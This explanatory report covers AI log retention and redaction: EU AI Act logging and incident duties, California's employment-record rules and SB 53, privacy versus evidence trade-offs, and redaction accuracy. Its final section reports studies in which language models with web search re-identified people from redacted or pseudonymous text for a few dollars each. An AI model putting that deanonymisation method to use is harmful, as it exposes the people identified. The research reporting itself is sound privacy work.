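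In addition to logs, the European Commission's *Article 74* gives authorities full access to a provider's documentation and to the data sets it used for training and testing, where they need these for their work. They can obtain source code only if they show that they need it to assess compliance and that they have exhausted the other methods or found them insufficient.

The responsible authority depends on the AI system. Financial supervisors usually oversee AI that banks use in their financial services. For AI used in policing, migration and the courts, countries must choose a data-protection authority or a body with similar independence. For recruitment software, each country chooses its own authority.

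The 2026 amendment moved supervision of some systems from national authorities to the European Commission's AI Office. Under the Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. In the example, a separate company makes the model, so a national authority supervises the vendor. If the model company sold its own recruitment agent, the AI Office would supervise that company, but the national authority would still supervise the employer.

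This division affects how well evidence is preserved. The amendment lets the AI Office order a company in its remit to keep all the data and documents the Office considers necessary to assess compliance. The order resembles a court's preservation order, and the AI Office can fine a company that ignores it. Article 74 gives national authorities no equivalent express power, although their general powers to demand information may have the same effect if they use them in time.

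Bodies that enforce equality law can also request the records. Since the amendment, they send their requests to the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the records from the provider or deployer where necessary. If the records aren't enough to determine whether discrimination occurred, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system.

### Serious incidents

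Providers must report serious incidents without waiting for a request. Under the Act, these include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A recruitment agent that discriminated against older applicants could therefore cause a reportable incident.

The European Commission's *Article 73* sets the deadlines for reporting an incident, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of it. The provider normally has up to 15 days, but only ten after a death and two after a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Article 73 doesn't expressly require the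 provider to stop deleting logs, but deleting them during the investigation would be hard to reconcile with the duty to cooperate.

Sources disagree about when incident reporting begins. The timeline at Digital Policy Alert, which tracks changes in technology law, gives 2 August 2026, while Latvijas Banka gives the same later dates as for the logging duties. The earlier date has a basis in the text, since the amendment postponed three sections of Chapter III and the incident-reporting provision, Article 73, is in Chapter IX. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the article that defines them is among those postponed, so Latvijas Banka's reading seems more workable.

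The Commission published draft guidance on incident reporting in September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which covers events up to at least May 2026, the final version had not appeared.

### The job application under the EU rules

Suppose the vendor first puts its agent on the market in spring 2028, and the employer rejects the applicant on 15 May that year. The Annex III duties then apply in full. Article 12 does not list what recruitment systems must log, so several answers in the table are inferences from the article's three purposes.

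| Record | Would the Act require it? | Who would have to keep it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times of the run; errors | Almost certainly, since monitoring depends on them | Vendor; employer if it controls a copy | Six months |
| Model version | Probably, to help identify substantial modifications | Vendor | Six months |
| Retrieval record | Arguable | Vendor, if the system logs it | Six months |
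| Values sent to the scoring tool; score of 41 | Probably, to detect errors such as 2 years instead of 12 | Vendor | Six months |
| Recommendation to reject | Probably, to detect skewed results | Vendor; employer if it controls a copy | Six months |
| Manager's approval at 11:32 | Probably, if the click is in the agent's software | Vendor; employer if it controls a copy | Six months |
| Full text of the application | Not expressly; an identifier may be enough | Whoever controls it, if the system logs it | Six months if logged; otherwise set by other laws |
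| Rejection letter | No, if the employer sends it separately | No one under these articles | None |
| Technical documentation | Yes, but not as a log | Vendor | Ten years from when the system goes on the market |

If the six months are counted from the day of the entry, the vendor may delete the log of the run on 15 November 2028. The applicant complains in September. The Commission explains in its guidance that anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The national authority could then request the vendor's log and ask the employer for the approval entry. If the authority could not finish its investigation because it lacked information about the language model, it could ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever information the Office considers relevant within 30 days. The model provider would normally have deleted its own copy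 of the May requests in June.

Article 21 gives this access to authorities, not to the applicant, whose own rights to data and an explanation come from other provisions.

### Is six months long enough?

The applicant in this example leaves the authority only about two months to act. If someone complained in December, a log that the vendor kept only for the minimum period would already be gone.

Whether a log still exists when a claim arrives depends partly on the deadline for claims, which varies widely between countries. Germany's General Equal Treatment Act normally gives a rejected applicant two months to claim compensation from the employer, so a log kept for six months would still exist. France's Labour Code allows five years from the time the discrimination comes to light, so an applicant there could claim well within the deadline and find that the vendor had lawfully deleted the log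 years earlier.

Discrimination also tends to show up in patterns across many decisions. If a company hires graduates once a year and keeps logs for six months, nobody can compare one year's recommendations with the next year's. If a rejected applicant learns a year later that the software marked down career breaks, the logs of their application would already have been deleted.

The Act mainly requires logs to be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, and six months is only the minimum. Arguably, a recruitment log should be kept for at least as long as applicants have to bring a claim. Employers also have their own reason to keep logs, because under EU equality law, once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none, which is harder without a log.

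These points weaken the objection but don't remove it. The Act gives no figure for an "appropriate" period in recruitment, and a vendor that must pay for storage and protect personal data has good reason to choose six months, the only number in the text. The employer's interest in keeping the log also depends on whether the log would help its case. An employer that suspects its software of discriminating may prefer to let the log be deleted after six months, provided that no claim or investigation has begun.

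### California's rules for employment records

California takes nearly the opposite approach, requiring long retention but not requiring anyone to build a system that creates logs. Its Civil Rights Council, which makes the state's rules on employment discrimination, issued regulations on automated decisions that took effect on 1 October 2025. Employers must keep employment records, including "automated-decision system data", for four years. This data includes the system's inputs and outputs, and the data used to develop or customise it for a particular employer. The rules apply even if the software only assists a human, so they would still cover the recruitment agent despite the manager's click.

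In the example, a California employer would have to keep the application and the recommendation until at least 15 May 2032. If the applicant filed a complaint, the employer would have to keep the relevant records until the case ended. Applicants generally have three years to complain to the state's Civil Rights Department, so the four-year retention period outlasts the deadline.

California's rule is therefore better suited to late complaints, but it may preserve less about how the software reached its result. An employer can keep every document it received and still have no record that the agent sent the number 2 to the scoring tool, because the rule doesn't require the vendor's software to log that step. That entry would probably exist under the EU rules, but only for six months.

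### SB 53 and redacted documents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates developers of the most powerful AI models. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. These documents concern a model's safety, and the law doesn't require logs of individual conversations or decisions.

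SB 53 allows developers to redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. A reader can then see, for example, that a developer removed test results for security reasons. If the state's attorney general later sues over a false statement in the document, the original should still exist for comparison. Until then, readers have to rely on the developer's description, because the law doesn't set up a routine check of redactions against the originals.

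The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Congress has not passed a comparable law for the whole country, although its members have proposed bills on frontier AI.

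## What are the arguments for keeping fewer logs, and for keeping more?

California's four-year rule for employment records preserves evidence for applicants who complain late, but also a file on everyone else who applied, which a thief or an opponent in a lawsuit could obtain. Supporters of shorter retention usually cite chatbots, because people tell them so much, while those who favor longer retention usually cite investigations, because harm often comes to light late.

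### What people confide to chatbots

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied complete ChatGPT histories that paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated in February 2026. A language model flagged 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages the volunteers had written as containing personal information. Half the volunteers had disclosed something personal within the first 14% of their messages.

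| Type of personal information | Share of flagged messages | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Job and education | 25.1% | 108,000 |
| Mental state, personality, mood | 11.6% | 50,000 |
| Location and mobility | 11.0% | 47,000 |
| Wealth and salary | 5.9% | 25,000 |
| Physical health | 3.9% | 17,000 |
| Religion | 3.0% | 13,000 |
| Account credentials | 1.9% | 8,000 |
| Criminal records | 0.4% | 1,600 |

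The true figures may be higher, because people with more to hide had good reason not to volunteer. The language model will also have misclassified some messages.

Other studies count whole conversations rather than messages. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports personal data in 35% of conversations, and in more than half of those about mental health. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found explicit personal health information in about 21% of roughly 179,000 conversations. In Zaman and Garimella's data, the two health categories make up less than 2% of all messages, but a study that counts conversations includes a long one even if it mentions an illness only once.

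Other evidence suggests that chats are less intimate than this. Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch* cites a study by OpenAI and Harvard researchers in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and "social-emotional issues". Both results can be true, because people reveal private things while asking for something else. Someone who wants help with a letter to a landlord may mention a debt and an illness. A company therefore can't protect its users by deleting only the chats about feelings.

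Users regard the material as private. In a survey reported in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), more than 80% of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents considered these conversations more sensitive than emails but less sensitive than texts and phone calls.

### Thieves, police and opponents in court

One argument for keeping fewer logs is that deleted records can't be stolen. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with more than a million log entries that included chat histories. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it. Such a leak could do more than embarrass users if it includes credentials like those in the table, since a password typed into a chat may give access to a bank account or an employer's network.

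Police and other government agencies can ask a provider for chats. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) allows disclosure only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* separates requests for account details, such as a name or payment information, from requests for content, such as a search warrant for prompts and files. OpenAI received 13 content requests in the second half of 2024. In the second half of 2025 it received 75 and disclosed data from 84 accounts. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 146 for the first half of 2026, which is small for a service with hundreds of millions of users but about eleven times the number eighteen months earlier. OpenAI reports US national security requests separately, and only in broad ranges.

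These requests usually start from a known suspect, but police can also start with a prompt and ask the company who typed it. Abdalla (2026), in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this a reverse search and describes an American child-safety case. A ChatGPT user had shared some prompts with an undercover federal officer, and the government used them to seek the user's identity. Abdalla considers the request properly limited but warns that police could misuse the technique without safeguards. A reverse search works only if the company has kept the prompts and can link them to an account, so a short retention period limits how far back police can search.

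Companies also report users to the police without being asked. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*, Anthropic's reviewers reported a user who had written to Claude about attacking a sheriff's office. Police arrested the user, who described the conversation as a diary, on a felony charge. Anthropic's published count of government requests doesn't include reports like this one, and OpenAI hasn't said how often it makes them.

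Deletion by the provider doesn't keep a chat private when there is another copy. Digital Trends' *Personal chats with ChatGPT are increasingly appearing in courts* describes a Missouri case in which a suspect let police search his phone. They found that he had asked ChatGPT whether investigators could tell he had damaged some cars, and he later pleaded guilty. *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* (Malkin, 2026) reports that prosecutors also cited a defendant's ChatGPT history when they brought charges over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles.

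In civil lawsuits, each side can demand relevant records from the other, a process called discovery. A teenager known in court papers as R.K.C. sued four social media companies over alleged harm to his mental health, and the companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) reports that the history included a question about his father's remark that a settlement would bring him a million dollars. His lawyer says the chats didn't affect the outcome, but that a fifteen-year-old may type things he "may not say to a therapist, a parent, or a friend". Waldvogel and De Vynck, in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, found 12 court cases over two years that cited chatbot logs. The real total is unknown, because lawyers and police don't have to present everything they collect.

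In a policy published in April 2026, OpenAI promises to notify users before it discloses their data in a civil case, if the law permits and it considers notice appropriate. Users who get this notice at least have a chance to object.

Self-censorship is harder to demonstrate. If people expect strangers to read their chats, they may not ask about an illness or a violent partner. After a 2025 court order made OpenAI preserve deleted chats, users complained on Reddit, but their complaints don't show that anyone self-censored. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), a small study of students, participants tended to disclose sensitive details if they thought the chatbot needed them, and the effort of hiding information also influenced their choices. Chat logs can't show how much people self-censor because they don't contain the questions people decided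 not to ask.

### Data minimisation and storage limitation

Two principles of European data-protection law support the case for fewer logs. Data minimisation requires an organisation to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and storage limitation requires it to keep that data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires. Ryan Kriger, a former lawyer at the US Federal Trade Commission, summarised the second principle in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025): "You don't retain the data for longer than you need it for." He doubts that companies that collect so much data care greatly about privacy.

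How long an organisation needs the data depends on the purpose, and the chance that it might be useful one day isn't a good enough reason to keep it. If the recruitment vendor only wants to sort applications, it can delete each record soon after the decision. If it also wants to check whether its agent treats older applicants worse, it needs records from many months. The principles still restrict what it keeps for this check. It may need the applicant's age group and the facts in the application, but not their street address.

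Users may also want long retention, for example so that a chatbot remembers an earlier conversation about their health. A New Jersey bill is meant to serve both interests. According to National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*, providers could keep chat logs for at most two years unless the law required longer. They would have to assess their chatbots every month for risks to users, and let users download their own logs. The bill was still in committee in November 2026. As the article describes it, the bill sets no minimum retention period, so a provider could presumably delete everything after a day.

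### The proposal for an AI privilege

In June 2025, shortly after the court's preservation order, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a legal "AI privilege" to keep AI conversations out of court. A privilege lets someone withhold certain communications, such as a client's discussions with a lawyer, even when they are relevant evidence. Altman (2025), in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, argued that chats may become "one of the most personally sensitive accounts you'll ever have" and deserve the protection that conversations with doctors and lawyers get. Under the proposal's exceptions, OpenAI's automated systems would still look for serious misuse, and its staff might review threats to someone's life, plans to harm others or a potential large cyberattack.

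In *Against an AI Privilege*, the law professor Ira Robbins argues that existing legal privileges protect relationships with people who have enforceable duties. A lawyer who betrays a client can lose the right to practise, but a chatbot has no licence, and its provider can rewrite its privacy terms. Courts don't treat even intimate diaries as privileged. Robbins expects that people would use an AI privilege to hide ordinary business documents by running them through a chatbot, and warns that it would "entrench corporate opacity precisely when courts need transparency". Robbins instead proposes short default retention periods, limits on what providers do with sensitive chats, and access under a judge's supervision.

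Altman has a stake in the argument, since OpenAI is a defendant in cases where chat logs are evidence. Peter Swire, a law professor who specialises in privacy, told Quartz that companies "always prefer to have rules that shield them from liability". He would consider legal privilege for chats with a chatbot that clearly announced it was acting as a doctor or lawyer, but not for every chat.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* points out that it is hard to justify hiding chats from a court while the provider can read them for training or advertising. A credible privilege might require the provider to give up its own access.

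Existing law may already cover more than either Altman or Robbins suggests. In *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, Roth and Wexler (2026) point out that lawyer-client privilege extends to outsiders whose help is necessary for legal advice, such as interpreters. They argue that it should also protect a client who uses a chatbot to organise facts for a lawyer. The work-product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation, including material that people prepare themselves. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge ruled that neither the privilege nor the doctrine protected a defendant's conversations with Claude, which investigators had found on his computer. Roth and Wexler consider the work-product ruling wrong. Courts in two other cases protected AI-assisted work by people who had no lawyer.

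Roth and Wexler's approach seems more practical because it protects people seeking legal help without sealing every chat. They accept that a suspect's questions about how to conceal a crime should remain available to prosecutors. Even a broad privilege would not stop thieves from stealing chats, nor would it by itself shorten the time a company keeps them. If each user held the privilege, a person suing OpenAI could release their own conversations but would have no right to release those of thousands of other users, which might show the same fault.

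### Late harms and missing evidence

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 for not warning police about the person who carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The province alleges that OpenAI had identified the person's ChatGPT account eight months before the attack. To test the allegation, a court would need to know what the account contained, when the company flagged it and who decided against calling the police. If OpenAI had deleted all records after 30 days, these would have been gone about seven months before the attack.

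Logs can also serve as evidence for users. By November 2025, plaintiffs in at least half a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI had alleged that its models were psychologically manipulative and harmful. Matthew Sag, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government that more requests for chat logs would "absolutely" follow. A person who says a chatbot encouraged a delusion needs the conversation to prove it, but may have deleted their own copy before they recognised the harm.

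Some faults are visible only across many records. If the recruitment agent reads "twelve years" as 2, a reviewer will probably treat it as an accident. But if 300 records show similar mistakes, nearly all on applications that use a foreign date format, the vendor has a fault to fix and a group of people to compensate. Robbins makes the related argument that regulators need access to a model's interactions to keep systems "safe and accountable".

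A short retention period can also help a company avoid liability. But in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, Maatman, Donoho and Ryan of the law firm Duane Morris conclude from the orders in the OpenAI copyright case that courts won't accept a conflict with privacy law as a "stand-alone excuse" to delete potentially relevant data. They advise companies to store such data separately instead ("segregation beats destruction").

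That advice helps only once a company can foresee a lawsuit. Before then, the company can generally delete logs on a routine schedule if no law requires it to keep them. A company that deletes logs after 30 days may sincerely want to protect its users, but it also deletes nearly all the evidence of its mistakes before anyone complains. An outsider can't tell which motive mattered more, and a person who needs the deleted records can't get them in either case.

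### Later use, and the power to delete

Much of the dispute is about whether limits on how logs can be used will hold once the logs exist. People who trust these limits can accept long retention, because they expect the logs to be available to investigators but not to advertisers, while people who don't trust them will want the logs deleted.

The record so far is mixed. The newspapers suing OpenAI told the court that their lawyers and experts had followed its confidentiality rules for two years and given the company "zero cause for concern". That is one party's account, though Bloomberg Government also quotes lawyers who saw almost no risk of misuse in that case. Companies' promises look weaker than the court's rules, because companies can change their terms and a preservation order can override a promise to delete, as one did at OpenAI in 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review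 Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users filed a proposed class action in September 2026. They allege that OpenAI misled people about their privacy while "strangers" at outside companies reviewed millions of chats. The court has not yet tested that claim.

Limits therefore seem to work best when they bind a few named people whom a judge can penalize. They work less well against uses nobody had in mind when the company collected the data. Encryption that the provider can't decrypt is stronger than a promise, but the provider could remove it in a later version. Removing names from the logs protects people less than it may appear to.

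The other disagreement is over who decides what to delete. Chatbot users have some control. In its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026), OpenAI counted 751,976 deletion requests worldwide in 2024 and said it had completed 739,248 at least in part. User control works well when the user is the only person with an interest in the chat. It fails in recruitment, where the employer and vendor control the applicant's record and the applicant may want it kept. It could also fail if a user deletes a threat against someone else.

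Lawmakers can set how long logs must be kept before anyone knows whom a particular record will help. This avoids the conflict of interest a company has when it decides alone. A judge can weigh the interests in a specific case much more carefully, but can only protect records that still exist.

### One million decisions under three policies

Suppose employers use the recruitment agent for one million decisions, spread evenly over a year. It misreads a fact in the application in 20,000 of them (2%), but nobody knows this yet. The vendor could delete every record after 30 days, keep a random 1% for two years and delete the rest immediately, or keep everything for two years.

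The 1% sample contains 10,000 records, of which about 200 will have errors. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.0027, so in 95% of samples the estimate will be within 0.3 percentage points of the true rate. Precision depends almost entirely on the number of records sampled, so a sample of 10,000 from ten million decisions would be about as precise. The reviewers still need the full text of each sampled application to recognise a misreading. The software must also choose the records at random, before anyone knows which ones are embarrassing.

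If an applicant complains in the eighth month after a decision, there is a 1% chance that the sample includes their record. If 100 applicants complain, the vendor will have one of their records on average, and there is a 37% chance that it will have none. Under the 30-day policy, it would certainly have none.

The sample is less useful for a year-end bias audit than its overall precision suggests. Suppose applicants over 55 make up 5% of the total and the agent misreads 3% of their applications. The sample contains about 500 of them, with perhaps 15 errors. The margin of error grows to 1.5 points, so the auditor couldn't reliably distinguish their 3% error rate from the 2% average. An employer that made 300 decisions would have about three records in the sample, too few to audit.

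The vendor could keep a larger share of the records from small groups, but would then have to record each applicant's age or ethnicity, which data minimisation discourages.

| | Delete after 30 days | Keep a random 1% for two years | Keep everything for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint in month eight | No record | 1% chance of a record | Record available |
| Error rate for the whole year | Last month only | Within about 0.3 points | Exact, if reviewers check every record |
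| Error rate for applicants over 55 | Last month only, about 4,100 records | Within about 1.5 points | Exact, if reviewers check all 50,000 |
| Records a thief could copy at the end of the year | About 82,000 | 10,000 | One million |

Under the 30-day policy, an auditor has plenty of records, but they are all from December. If the vendor replaced the language model in July, none of the records cover the version that handled applications in spring. The vendor could count errors each month before deleting the logs, but outsiders couldn't recheck the counts or investigate a question that nobody had thought of at the time.

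Deleting logs after 30 days suits conversations whose main risk is exposure, and it leaves enough time to fix faults that people notice quickly. Keeping a random sample is the best way to measure how often a system goes wrong, because it puts the fewest people at risk, but it is almost no help to someone who wants a decision corrected. Only keeping every log helps that person reliably, and it is also the best of the three options for detecting bias against small groups. For hiring, the vendor would do better to keep every record, with strict limits on access, until the deadline for claims has passed, and then keep only a sample.

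## How are logs redacted, and what does redaction lose?

A vendor that keeps every application until the deadline for claims has passed will probably have to show some of them to outsiders, such as an auditor or a court. These readers rarely need the applicants' names, so the vendor makes a redacted copy of the source log. Software does most of the redaction, because few organisations can pay people to read millions of records. It looks for text that could identify someone, then removes or alters whatever its privacy rule covers. The copy may still identify people, or it may no longer contain the evidence the auditor needs.

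### Finding the identifying text

The simplest redaction programs search for patterns. An email address has an @ sign and a domain, and an American phone number has ten digits, so a program can find both quickly without interpreting the text. Names follow no fixed pattern. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested four designs on 100 synthetic CVs, each with nine personal details to remove. The pattern-based program already had the applicant's name and could search for it. It caught 800 of the 900 details, or 88.9%. All 100 that it missed were names of referees, which it did not have.

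A classifier that recognises names from the surrounding words (named-entity recognition) solved this problem. Every design that included one caught all 900 details, and the fastest added about 13 milliseconds to a request that took nine seconds. Real CVs would be harder, because the synthetic ones shared a layout and drew their referees from a list of five names. The classifier also mistook "jack" in "pallet jack", a warehouse tool, for a person until the engineers added a list of exceptions.

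A general-purpose language model can do the same job from written instructions. It costs more to run, but *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that language models generally handled unusually written details better than classifiers did. GPT-4.1 also worked about as well in Spanish and Chinese as in English. Presidio, a free Microsoft tool that combines patterns with name recognition, did much worse outside English.

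### Deciding what is private

Redaction involves finding sensitive text and then deciding whether to remove it. OpenAI (2026) separates these steps in the model card for Privacy Filter, a small redaction model that anyone can download. The model marks text in eight categories, such as people's names, account numbers and passwords. The organisation using it then decides whether to mask each item, replace it or send it to a human reviewer.

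This decision is hard because the same fact can be harmless in one place and sensitive in another, like a phone number in a public directory and in a medical record. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a disclosure violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to 200 documents, labelling some items as private in any setting and others as dependent on context. When 85 people redacted extracts, they removed 89.4% of the always-private items but only 47.7% of the context-dependent ones. Some people removed nearly all of the context-dependent items and others hardly any.

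On the same extracts, leading language models scored slightly higher than the participants' pooled choices (0.81 against 0.77, where 1 is perfect). But whether a tool removes a context-dependent item has little effect on its score, provided that any removal is clean. So the scores don't show that the models make better decisions in cases where people disagree.

Whether to redact some details, such as an employer's name in a chat, depends on context. The name reveals something about the user, but an auditor may need it to find out which employers' decisions people complain about. Two careful organisations could redact the same log and produce copies that support different audits, so an auditor needs the redaction rules as well as the redacted copy.

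### One message under four treatments

Suppose Marta Keller, an invented job applicant in Germany, asks a chatbot how long she has to claim compensation for age discrimination. The chatbot wrongly says she has until 15 August, though Germany's usual two-month limit began when she received the rejection on 15 May. An auditor wants to know how often the chatbot makes this mistake and whom it affects. In every version below, the auditor can also read the chatbot's reply.

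| Treatment | Keller's message | What the auditor can still find out |
|---|---|---|
| None (source log) | "I'm Marta Keller, 58, a crane inspector in Celle. Hallwig rejected me on 15 May because of my age. How long do I have to claim?" | Everything below, and who she is |
| Deleting the sentences with identifying details | "How long do I have to claim?" | That a user asked about a deadline |
| Masking | "I'm ████, ██, a crane inspector in ████. ████ rejected me on ████ because of my age. How long do I have to claim?" | That the question was about age discrimination, and where text is missing |
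| Generalising | "I'm in my fifties and work in construction in Germany. A company rejected me in May because of my age. How long do I have to claim?" | That the deadline was wrong, and whether such errors affect some age groups more |
| Pseudonyms | "I'm PERSON-1, 58, a crane inspector in PLACE-1. COMPANY-1 rejected me on DATE-1 because of my age. How long do I have to claim?" | Whether PERSON-1 came back, and how many complaints concern COMPANY-1 |

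Deletion is the worst way to redact a log for an audit because it can leave no trace. A reader of the second version might think that Keller gave no dates and the chatbot invented one. Masks show where something is missing, and a label such as "date" on each mask would show what kind of information was removed.

The auditor can check the deadline from the generalised version, because two months after any day in May is in July. But somebody had to know that the auditor would need the country and the month. If the organisation had replaced "Germany" with "Europe", the auditor could not have checked the answer.

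Pseudonyms preserve links between records only if the software assigns them consistently. If numbering restarts in every chat, COMPANY-1 will refer to a different company each time. The software that Yashwant and colleagues tested gives "ANDRE KOWALCZYK" and "Andre Kowalczyk" the same number but gives "Andre" alone a different one, so a reader could mistake one applicant for two. Pseudonyms also protect people less than the other treatments do. Someone may keep the list that links them to real names, and even without it, details such as age and occupation can identify a person, as with a 58-year-old crane inspector. European data-protection law still treats such records as personal data.

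### Recall and precision

Engineers measure redaction tools by two kinds of error. Recall is the share of private items that the tool masked, and precision is the share of masked items that were private:

recall = correct masks ÷ (correct masks + missed items)

precision = correct masks ÷ (correct masks + wrong masks)

Even an accurate redaction tool can make many errors in a large log. Suppose a log holds 20 million chats, of which 2 million contain one name each. A tool with 99% recall masks 1.98 million names and leaves 20,000 exposed. If its precision is 94%, it also masks about 126,000 items that aren't names. Engineers can usually adjust a tool to miss fewer names, but it will then mask more harmless text.

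OpenAI's results for Privacy Filter show how much both figures depend on the text:

| Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text in several languages | 98.0% | 94.0% |
| Passwords and keys in program code | 96.5% | 74.7% |
| Synthetic medical and legal questions | 79.5% | 41.4% |
| The same questions, after extra training on similar examples | 96.0% | 96.3% |
| Phone numbers just after words such as "my phone number" | 91.9% | 99.3% |
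| Phone numbers with no such words | 31.8% | 92.2% |

The 41.4% partly reflects different definitions of private information. The test set counts only details about the person who asks the question, so Privacy Filter was penalised when it masked other people's names. The extra training taught it the test set's definition. An organisation that buys a redaction tool therefore can't assume that the developer's figures apply to its own logs, and would have to measure the tool's errors on a sample of them.

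The results for phone numbers matter for chats, where people often answer a question with just a number. OpenAI also tested messages where someone introduces a code word for an account number and gives the number much later, and recall fell as the distance between the two grew.

Another weakness of recall is that it gives every missed item equal weight. A tool could mask every mention of gender, miss a few dates of birth and still score high, although a date of birth does far more than gender to identify someone. Krčo and colleagues therefore measured directly whether people could be re-identified. They generated medical consultations, meetings and chatbot conversations about synthetic people with realistic American census characteristics, and ran 12 redaction tools on the texts. They then used GPT-4.1 to guess the missing details. They counted a person as re-identified if the model recovered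 a direct identifier, such as an address, or enough other facts to narrow the possibilities to fewer than five people in the United States.

On average, 44% of people remained identifiable when the texts gave details in a standard form, and 69% when the texts used slang or odd formatting. Microsoft's commercial Azure tool did best on the standard texts, at 22%, but it also often masked harmless text. The researchers chose profiles that a few facts were very likely to identify, so the rates would be lower for a random group. The ranking of the tools is probably more useful than the percentages.

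### How over-redaction biases an audit

OpenAI warns that too much redaction can remove context that reviewers and auditors need. The missing context is easy to overlook because a search of the redacted copy still returns results.

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that users mention a company 1,000 times and a tool masks 600 of these mentions because the company's name looks like a surname. An auditor who searches for the name finds 400. If the auditor knows that the tool masked 60% of mentions, they can divide 400 by 0.4 to get the correct total. Without the masking rate, they can't correct the count, because the same 400 results could come from 500 mentions with 20% masked or from 4,000 with 90% masked.

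Redaction can also distort comparisons. Suppose users complain 1,000 times each about two employers, Morgan and Hallwig. Because Morgan is also a common surname, the tool masks 60% of the mentions of Morgan but only 10% of those of Hallwig. The auditor will find 400 complaints about Morgan and 900 about Hallwig, so Hallwig will appear to be more than twice as bad.

The log's holder can measure the masking rate by comparing a sample of the redacted copy with the source log. If the tool masked 60% of 500 randomly chosen mentions of a company, the margin of error is about four percentage points. The auditor could estimate that the 400 visible mentions came from about 900 to 1,120 in the source log. The holder would need a separate sample for each company in a comparison. The correction would also fail if the tool masked the name more often in complaints than in praise. This could happen if complaints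 tend to name managers and the tool masks whole phrases.

OpenAI says that Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions, so names that were rare in its training data are more likely to be left unredacted. A single recall figure for the whole log hides this difference.

### Identifying people without their names

A tool could mask every name and still leave people identifiable from what they wrote. In August 2006, the American internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by more than 650,000 users for researchers to study. It had replaced each account name with a number, but the number still linked three months of one person's searches. Reporters at *The New York Times* traced one number to a woman in Georgia, partly through her searches for local services and for people with her surname. AOL withdrew the file within days, but others had already copied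 it.

Reporters had to spend time identifying that one person, and the effort required protected most of the other users. Language models have made this work much cheaper. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their profiles to their real identities. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to a language model with web search. The model correctly identified 226 people (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers note that people who publish their identity are probably easier to find than people who try to hide it.

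Researchers have also identified people in text that a company had redacted for publication. Anthropic released 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with some details removed, and 125 of them were with scientists. Tianshi Li, in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), found 24 scientists' interviews that mentioned a publication and, using a model with web search, identified the publication in six of them. In several of these six, the interviewee had revealed the identifying details gradually while answering the AI interviewer's follow-up questions. Lermen and colleagues identified nine of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, but also named two people who didn't fit the transcripts. In both studies, the researchers had to judge whether a match was correct, because nobody had published the true identities.

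Wen and Li (2026) avoided this problem in *AgentDoxx* by generating 822 interviews from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The researchers knew who each interview was about, so they could check every guess. The five best of 15 model set-ups each identified 47% to 48% of the people. Three models that anyone can download identified 15% to 28% even without web search, from what they had learned in training. A company therefore can't prevent identification just by restricting its own models.

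Wen and Li then chose 143 interviews that at least one model had identified, and masked the names in them with Presidio. At least one of 12 model set-ups still identified the person in 85.3% of these interviews. An attacker who used all 12 would also get wrong names, but masking reduced the average accuracy of a single set-up only from 75.1% to 62.0%. Presidio changed less than half a percent of the characters. The remaining clues were ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a time period.

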